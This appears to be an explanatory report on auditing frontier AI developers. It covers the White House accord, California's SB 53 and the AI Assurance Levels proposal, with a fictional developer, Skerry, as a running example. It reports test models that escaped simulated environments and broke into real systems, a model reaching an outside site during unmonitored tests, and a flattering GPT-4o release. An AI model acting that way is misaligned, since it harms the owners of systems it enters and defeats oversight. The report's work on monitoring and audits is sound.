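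Until then, an employer that buys Ostler's tool will receive a first-party claim, though one backed by legal penalties. The Act entitles the employer to instructions that state the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Ostler must give the full technical documentation to the authorities on request, but not to customers, so the employer will still have to ask for the bias tests.

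## The White House accord: safety teams, outside auditors and board committees

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out how frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, should check their own work. The accord is voluntary, and the United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" in the accord's name means AI.

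The accord also matters to customers of smaller vendors, such as Tarn, that rent their models from other companies. Tarn's customers can ask to see its release log, but they have no practical way to inspect the company that trained the model.

### The four commitments

The accord is two pages long, and one of those is for signatures, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The American Presidency Project, an online archive, holds the text, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

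1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
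3. Independent assessments of the same things by an outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and outside auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord set no deadlines. In early October Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the deadlines below, which come from Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

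| Layer | Deadline | Evidence it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | The written standards, alerts, and records of what staff did about them |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December | A list of findings, each with a severity, an owner and the date of the fix |
| Outside assessment | Hire an auditor by 31 December | A contract that states the scope, and later a report |
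| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January | Minutes, and the papers the directors received |

The companies' deadline for hiring auditors is a month before their deadline for finishing the standards that the auditors will presumably check. Hiring early gives auditors time to learn how a company works, but the company may be tempted to ask them for help with the standards, and they would then be auditing their own advice. When the board committees first meet in January, they may have no audit results to discuss.

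### What the evidence would be worth

The written standards matter most, because the other layers need something to check against. If a standard requires staff to review every serious alert within 24 hours, an auditor can compare the time of each alert with the time of its review.

The internal team's findings are first-party evidence, but the team can see far more than any outsider. The team's value depends on whether managers have to listen to it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff's security concerns months before its technology was involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A team that reports only to the executive in charge of releases could easily be ignored too.

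The board committee is supposed to prevent this by letting the team and the auditor report to directors without going through management. The law already requires something similar for the accounts of US listed companies, where an audit committee of independent directors appoints the financial auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. The accord's committee receives the auditor's reports, but the accord doesn't give it the power to choose the auditor. The committee's minutes could show that the directors heard about a problem and decided what to do. Minutes are often brief, though, so the papers attached to them may be more informative.

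### How a finding might reach the board

Skerry, a fictional frontier developer, tests its models in closed environments. Its standards require automatic monitoring of every test for connections to outside systems.

In early March, Skerry's internal team checks whether the monitoring system covered all of February's tests by comparing its records with the company's computing bills. The bills show 400 tests, but the system recorded only 372. The other 28 ran on a contractor's computers, which Skerry had started using in January without connecting them to the monitoring system. The team reads the logs of those 28 tests and finds one in which the model reached an outside website but did no damage. The team rates the finding as serious, Skerry stops using the contractor's computers, and engineers connect them to the monitoring system two weeks later.

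The outside auditor arrives in April. She repeats the comparison for every test since the repair and finds none missing. She asks why the gap arose and learns that engineers can start using new computers without telling the monitoring staff. The repair fixed one lapse without correcting this design flaw. The head of product wants her to call the flaw minor because nobody was harmed. She keeps her rating and includes his objection in her report.

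The board committee meets on 22 April, twelve days before Skerry plans to release a new model. Ten of the 28 unmonitored tests were safety tests of that model. The directors can release it on time and accept the uncertainty, or repeat the ten tests and release it two weeks late. They choose the delay, with one director dissenting, and order that no computer may run tests until the monitoring staff have approved it. The minutes record the options, the vote and the name of the executive responsible. In June the internal team checks that the new rule works.

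The result depended on where the internal team got its list of tests. If the team had used the monitoring system's own records, it would have found that the system had covered all 372 tests listed there, and the auditor and the directors would have received a clean report.

The accord would not require Skerry to tell its customers about the finding, so Tarn would know only that the new model came out two weeks late.

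### What the accord leaves out

*The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (Desai, 2026) is the best-known criticism of the accord. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which certified Workday and, as her article discloses, sells the kind of assurance she discusses. She welcomes the accord but objects that it calls for independent assessments without defining independence, the qualifications assessors need, or rules for conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks.

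She proposes minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and outside review of the assessors' own work. Reports would state their scope, limitations and important findings.

Desai is right about the gap, because the accord, unlike the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, would let Skerry hire the firm that built its monitoring system as its auditor. Her remedies would also benefit Schellman. Limiting the work to accredited firms might favour experienced auditors who know little about how models behave and shut out small research groups that know a great deal. Desai partly recognises this problem, saying that assessments need both kinds of expertise and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole system. Accreditation also wouldn't stop auditors from wanting to please their clients.

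The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan notes. If Skerry adopts its standards on 31 January and the auditor wants to see three months of records, she can't report before May. A quicker report could cover only the design of the controls. The accord doesn't specify how deeply she must look either, although one proposal would grade audits by depth.

The companies also don't have to publish anything the auditors find. If the reports stay private, it is hard to see how the four layers could give customers and the public confidence in the technology, as the accord says they will. Companies have a good reason to withhold some details, because a description of a gap in monitoring could help an attacker. But a summary could safely give the auditor's name, the scope and dates of the audit, the number of serious findings, and how many the company has yet to fix.

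Finally, the accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor might break existing laws against deceiving customers or investors, but one that openly abandoned the accord would mainly risk its reputation.

### The case for starting with voluntary terms

The accord's main advantage is speed. Its signatories are due to have auditors three months after signing, while the EU's binding duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools won't start until December 2027. Congress is at an impasse over AI and Trump opposes new federal legislation, according to Duball, so the realistic alternative in Washington was probably nothing.

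It is also hard to write a good law before anyone knows which controls work. The signatories agreed to keep developing standards together and accepted that turning the commitments into law later may make sense. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions open. Londono wrote it for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation.

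Trump made a weaker argument, telling reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. If that were a good reason to avoid regulation, it would also be a reason to doubt the outside audits he had just endorsed.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. The race is a problem for a voluntary scheme because if Skerry delays a model by two weeks to repeat its tests and a rival doesn't, Skerry may lose customers. A law could hold both companies to the same rule.

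Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, also wants binding rules. Its December paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, along with assessments by qualified third parties. The testing would apply to whichever companies lead the field, several of which compete with Microsoft, but the proposal does address the weakness that Pascal identifies.

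Voluntary terms make sense as an experiment if outsiders can see the results. The signatories have not promised to tell lawmakers which controls failed or what the repairs cost, and lawmakers will need that information if they want to build on the accord.

### California's binding rules

California already has a law that covers some of the same subjects. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, exactly a year before the accord. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

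These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes these as risks that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer largely chooses its own methods, but it can be penalised for breaking its framework. If Skerry's framework promised to monitor every test, Skerry could be penalised for the 28 that went unmonitored.

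| | White House accord | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Minimum internal standards | A public framework |
| Outside assessment | Yes | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing risks |
| Independent board committee | Yes | Not required |
| Incident reports to government | None | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
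| Whistleblowers | No protection | No retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks; an anonymous channel for reports |
| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The Attorney General can sue to enforce the law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A $1 million fine is small for companies of this size, but one lapse might involve several violations, and a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity.

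The whistleblower protection, which the accord itself does not provide, could make the accord's second layer work better. If Skerry's managers hid the finding about the 28 tests, an engineer who believed it pointed to a catastrophic risk could report it without relying on their goodwill.

Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, mostly as events that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that entered another company's systems during a test without hurting anyone.

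*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while government bodies check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors consider the law a first step and think California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One co-author now works for Anthropic and another for the Office of Emergency Services, so the group knows the subject well, but some of them have an interest in it.

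As of November 2026, California was still settling basic questions, such as how detailed the frameworks must be. The Attorney General does not appear to have announced any lawsuit under the law. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident invoke the California law, though their main claim rests on a computer fraud law. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, while the federal government has actively opposed state rules for frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

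### What Anthropic disclosed about its own incidents

The accord's language about hacking followed disclosures by three of its signatories. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had described tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 and analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

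Customers learned from this that Anthropic's test environments were less isolated than its staff had believed, and that the problem had affected more than one test. They also learned that Anthropic would investigate its own failures and publish an unflattering conclusion. They could not have learned any of this from a certificate or benchmark score.

Much of the account still rested on Anthropic's word. The owners of the affected systems could check some facts against their own records, such as when a model got in. They could not check whether Anthropic's logs were complete, whether the company had fixed the misconfiguration everywhere, whether someone else reading the same logs would agree that the models had concealed nothing, or whether there were other cases. The four cases do not include a separate incident that UK government testers reported.

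An outside auditor under the accord could look for further cases. She would need a complete list of tests, from a source such as the computing bills, and the network records for each test. If she checked 300 of 50,000 tests at random and found no new incident, she could be 95% confident only that there were fewer than 500 incidents in all. She should therefore have software search the records of every test and use her sample to check that the search works.

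## AI Assurance Levels: a proposal for auditing frontier developers

To search the records of every test, Anthropic's auditor would need far more access than developers usually give outsiders. The White House accord commits its signatories to outside assessment but does not specify how thorough it must be. Eight months earlier, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed specifying this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much the auditor can see, how much time she has, and how much she relies on what the company tells her.

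Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that launched in the same month. Fortune (2026) reported that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute wants to make audits of frontier developers effective and universal. It planned some pilot audits but does not aim to become an audit firm.

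The proposal covers developers whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best. It leaves out companies like Tarn that only build on someone else's model. But Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if the developer it relies on had also been audited.

### Why they would audit the whole company

A finding can be true of one product and misleading about the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. At Skerry, the fictional frontier developer, they might look like this:

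- Skerry's public chatbot has good safeguards, but its engineers use a stronger, unreleased model with fewer restrictions.
- After the audit, somebody loosens a filter or gives the chatbot a new tool. The model is the same, but the product is not the one the auditor tested.
- The model refuses harmful requests in a chat, but carries one out when other software splits it into many small steps.
- Customers can reach the model only through a secure interface, but the files containing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are poorly guarded. A thief who copied them could run the model without any of Skerry's filters.

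The last danger is not far-fetched, since thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

Auditors would examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance. Records of hardware use can reveal an undisclosed training run. Governance includes who decides on releases and what pressure they are under, which helps auditors judge how far to trust the documents those people write.

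An audit this broad is also harder to do consistently. Two auditors will usually agree on whether a model gave them a bomb recipe, but they may well disagree about whether a company has a good safety culture. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet written detailed, widely accepted criteria for these audits.

### The four levels

| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
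|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Scope | One system and the decisions about it | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Anything the company does | Anything, including possible tampering with hardware |
| Access | Several versions of the model through an API; a few internal documents | Part of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety-related messages | The same, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections |
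| Reliance on the company's statements | Heavy | Moderate: the auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes her samples are representative | Low: she checks every important claim | Very low |
| Resistance to deception | Almost none | Can expose cherry-picked results, but not a sustained cover-up | Can expose most concealment | Meant to withstand a determined, well-funded cheat |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
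| When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon, and Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures very uncertain.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. That group might include, for example, any company that had, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the best. The proposal doesn't yet recommend requiring AAL-3 or AAL-4 of anyone, but it calls for the leading companies to run pilots. It says governments might eventually need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

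AAL-1 is a low bar, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some other fields would not call it an audit. They count a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, among the first examples of AAL-1. METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

The recommended levels also fall short of what the argument for auditing whole companies requires. That argument depends heavily on systems outsiders don't know about, such as Skerry's unreleased model. An AAL-2 auditor cannot rule out secret training runs or hidden systems, and only AAL-3 puts everything in scope. For now, customers should read even an AAL-2 report as evidence only about the parts of the company the auditor examined.

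### One claim at each level

Skerry's release rule requires staff to run twelve tests for dangerous abilities on the final version of a model before it goes on sale. Every result must be below a set limit, and the head of safety must sign. In September Skerry launches a model and announces, "We followed our release rule."

At AAL-1, the auditor receives the rule, a summary of the twelve results, and an executive's statement that staff followed the rule. She spends three weeks testing the model through the API and finds no dangerous abilities. She would have noticed if the summary had listed only eleven tests. She can report that nothing she saw contradicts the claim, but she is taking Skerry's word that staff tested the final version and that the signature came before the launch.

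An AAL-2 auditor gets the test logs and the release records. She interviews the people who ran the tests and repeats three of the twelve herself. She uses a statistical "signature" of the model to check that customers are using the one she examined. The logs show that staff tested version 14 on 1 September. Customers are using version 15, which had another week of training, so Skerry has broken its rule. Testing version 15 now may show that it is harmless, but it won't make Skerry's claim true.

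If the versions had matched, she might have concluded, as in the paper's example for AAL-2, that she had reproduced the company's evaluations and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". She should also say how many tests she repeated, because if Skerry had falsified one of the twelve results, a random sample of three would have had only a 25% chance of including it.

Now suppose staff did test version 15, but it failed one test in August, and managers deleted the log, made the test easier and reran it. An AAL-2 auditor would probably see only the second result, unless somebody told her about the first. An AAL-3 auditor reads internal messages about safety and follows major decisions as the company makes them, so she would have a good chance of seeing staff discuss the failure.

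She might still miss it if the managers had discussed it only in person and altered the monitoring software to hide the first run. An AAL-3 auditor assumes that the monitoring works, but AAL-4 auditors do not. They work in several independent teams and have hardware records that Skerry can't quietly change. Those records would show that some of its computers had been busy in August with a job that appears nowhere else. A reward for whistleblowers would also give an engineer a reason to speak up. If the teams found nothing, they could conclude that Skerry had followed its rule, even assuming it was willing to cheat, unless it had used a method nobody had thought of.

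A company can truthfully claim to follow a rule that is a bad one. OpenAI, for example, followed its own process when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice, as well as with its own promises.

### Keeping the auditors independent

Under the proposal, a lead auditor could not own shares in the company she audits, and the rest of her team would have to disclose theirs. Audit firms would have to keep audits strictly separate from consulting. People who moved between developers and auditors would face a waiting period, although recent employees might help with a narrow technical task. Companies would have to use standard contract terms, which would make it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor.

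Under the proposal, an auditor's fee could not depend on the audit's result. Auditors would still hope for repeat business, so Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying them. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues also want to limit how much of an audit firm's revenue comes from one client. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15%, but there are very few frontier developers. Even a firm that audited all six of the accord's signatories for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get about 17% of its revenue from each, which is above either limit. They suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that firms could take on other work.

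Finally, they propose a body like the PCAOB to set standards, inspect audits and withdraw the credentials of bad auditors.

Some of the people who wrote the proposal would gain from a larger market for audits. Two work for AIUC, which helps to fund AVERI, and others work for organisations that test models or products. Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered AVERI free use of their models. Brundage discloses these ties and says that no donor provides most of AVERI's money. These interests are a reason to let outsiders help decide who qualifies as an auditor, though they don't undermine the case for grading audits.

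### Handling secrets

An auditor with deep access could leak a company's most valuable property, or have it stolen from her. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, or on computers the company issues and monitors. Different auditors could examine different secrets, so that none of them knew everything. AI might also summarise documents and leave out details the auditor doesn't need, though she would then have to trust the summary.

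Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If Skerry saw them, it could train its model to pass, so companies would have to promise not to keep the questions or train on them without permission. In one trial, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used software and secure chips that protected both sides' secrets during a test, but only with a small model that was not in commercial use.

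A cryptographic method called a "zero-knowledge proof" may eventually let Skerry prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but the method still needs too much computing to be practical at this scale. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed this and other ways to check AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights.

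If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, much as financial auditors can qualify their opinion when a client withholds evidence. The directors and relevant executives would receive the auditor's full report. Unlike the accord, the proposal would also require a public summary of the report's scope, assurance level and conclusions, which the auditor would confirm was fair.

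### How much access is enough

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes a more modest kind of assessment. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three roles for outsiders. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning. They can test the model with their own methods, including attacks. They can also supplement the developer's staff, as when a biologist helps design a test for dangerous knowledge of viruses. This help is useful, but the biologist could not then audit the test impartially.

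The Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and weights. It expects developers to decide when to bring assessors in and how deep the assessment should go. In some cases it would accept the developer's own employees as assessors, if they were independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough. They would let auditors choose their methods and widen the audit if they found something worrying.

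The two reports also differ on the purpose of an assessment. The Forum wants to improve and confirm a developer's work on its models, and it explicitly leaves wider auditing out of its report. Brundage and colleagues want to give sceptical outsiders grounds to believe or disbelieve the company's claims. At Skerry, one of the Forum's reviewers could check whether the twelve results justified the release. But the Forum acknowledges that such a review relies on documents describing how a system is meant to work, which may not be how it works in practice. The reviewer might therefore never discover that staff had tested the wrong version.

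In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate how much different kinds of outside access to a model increase risks such as theft and sabotage. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with Google's support and advice from 39 experts. Permission to change a model's internal workings is the most dangerous, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Permission to read the internals creates a high risk of theft. Even ordinary questioning can help someone find a way around the safeguards. The ratings are mostly expert judgements, which they describe as indicative.

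The RUSI report has its own scale, from AL1 to AL3, which is easy to confuse with the AALs. RUSI's levels measure only how much of a model an outsider can see or change, while the AALs also cover time, scope and trust. The numbers don't match either. An AAL-1 auditor sees the scores a model assigns to possible next words, which RUSI places at AL2. A contract that promised "level 1 access" could therefore leave an AAL-1 auditor without those scores.

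Hurel and colleagues decline to define "sufficient access", but they want developers and evaluators to agree on a definition. They also recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, with passwords that expire and a record of each session. At least five of Brundage's co-authors contributed to RUSI's work, so the two reports don't come from opposing groups. Brundage's report is mainly about what auditors need to know, while RUSI's is mainly about how to give them access safely.

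Giving an auditor only the minimum access she needs is sensible, but a developer with something to hide will want that minimum to be small. At Skerry, the logs, release records and interviews were the most useful evidence. None of these would give an auditor the weights, and RUSI's ratings cover models, data and computing systems, not minutes or interviews. A developer could therefore let an auditor check its release rule thoroughly without granting the most dangerous kinds of access. It would still have to protect the test results, which an attacker could use to find the model's weaknesses.

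### What has happened since, and what stands in the way

Some developers have since given outsiders more access. In August 2026, METR published an independent investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions and raw reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Even at one million tokens each, one person reading full time would need about 30 years to read them all. METR used AI to analyse the transcripts, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in API credits, but worried about whether it could trust the results.

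METR spent that sum on computing for a single incident, yet it is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit. Those estimates may therefore be too low for cases with this much evidence. An auditor who relies on AI also has to test the AI, for example by hiding known violations in a set of transcripts and counting how many it finds.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to work as "embedded" evaluators. They include METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give such evaluators the same access as employees. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made that pledge after Anthropic made a similar one. The shortfall matters because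 Brundage and colleagues see embedded auditors with employee-level access as one practical route to the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 requires.

Qualified people are also scarce. One audit may need experts in AI testing, cybersecurity, biology and corporate governance, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialist firms, and they suggest training academics. AVERI's target budget is about $460,000 per employee per year. At that rate, a $1 million audit would pay for about two people for a year, a small team to examine several AI systems and the company behind them. Auditors might also avoid the riskiest companies for fear of being sued over a critical report. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue.

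Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit conclusion state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and expire when those conditions change. Auditors might review governance once or twice a year, examine each major release, and use software to watch for changes to filters and instructions. This is a good plan, but there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

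Developers also have little reason to volunteer for an audit. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue only 0.2% of that revenue, so price is not the main obstacle. The company may worry more about leaks, delays and an embarrassing result. Business customers could insist on an audit, but some developers hardly sell to businesses, and a developer that skips the audit may reach the market sooner. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI for areas such as health and defence. They also want governments to clarify whether insurance covers harm from AI, so that insurers have a reason to ask for audits. They consider a general legal requirement but don't commit to one.

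An audit must also have consequences. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen, a former responsible-AI lead at Meta, thinks outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe. The evidence from Gujarat supports her, because honest audits there mainly cleaned up the plants that risked severe penalties. If Skerry's auditor reports that Skerry sold an untested version, somebody must be able to stop sales of that version until Skerry has run the tests. Under the accord, that would have to be Skerry's own board.
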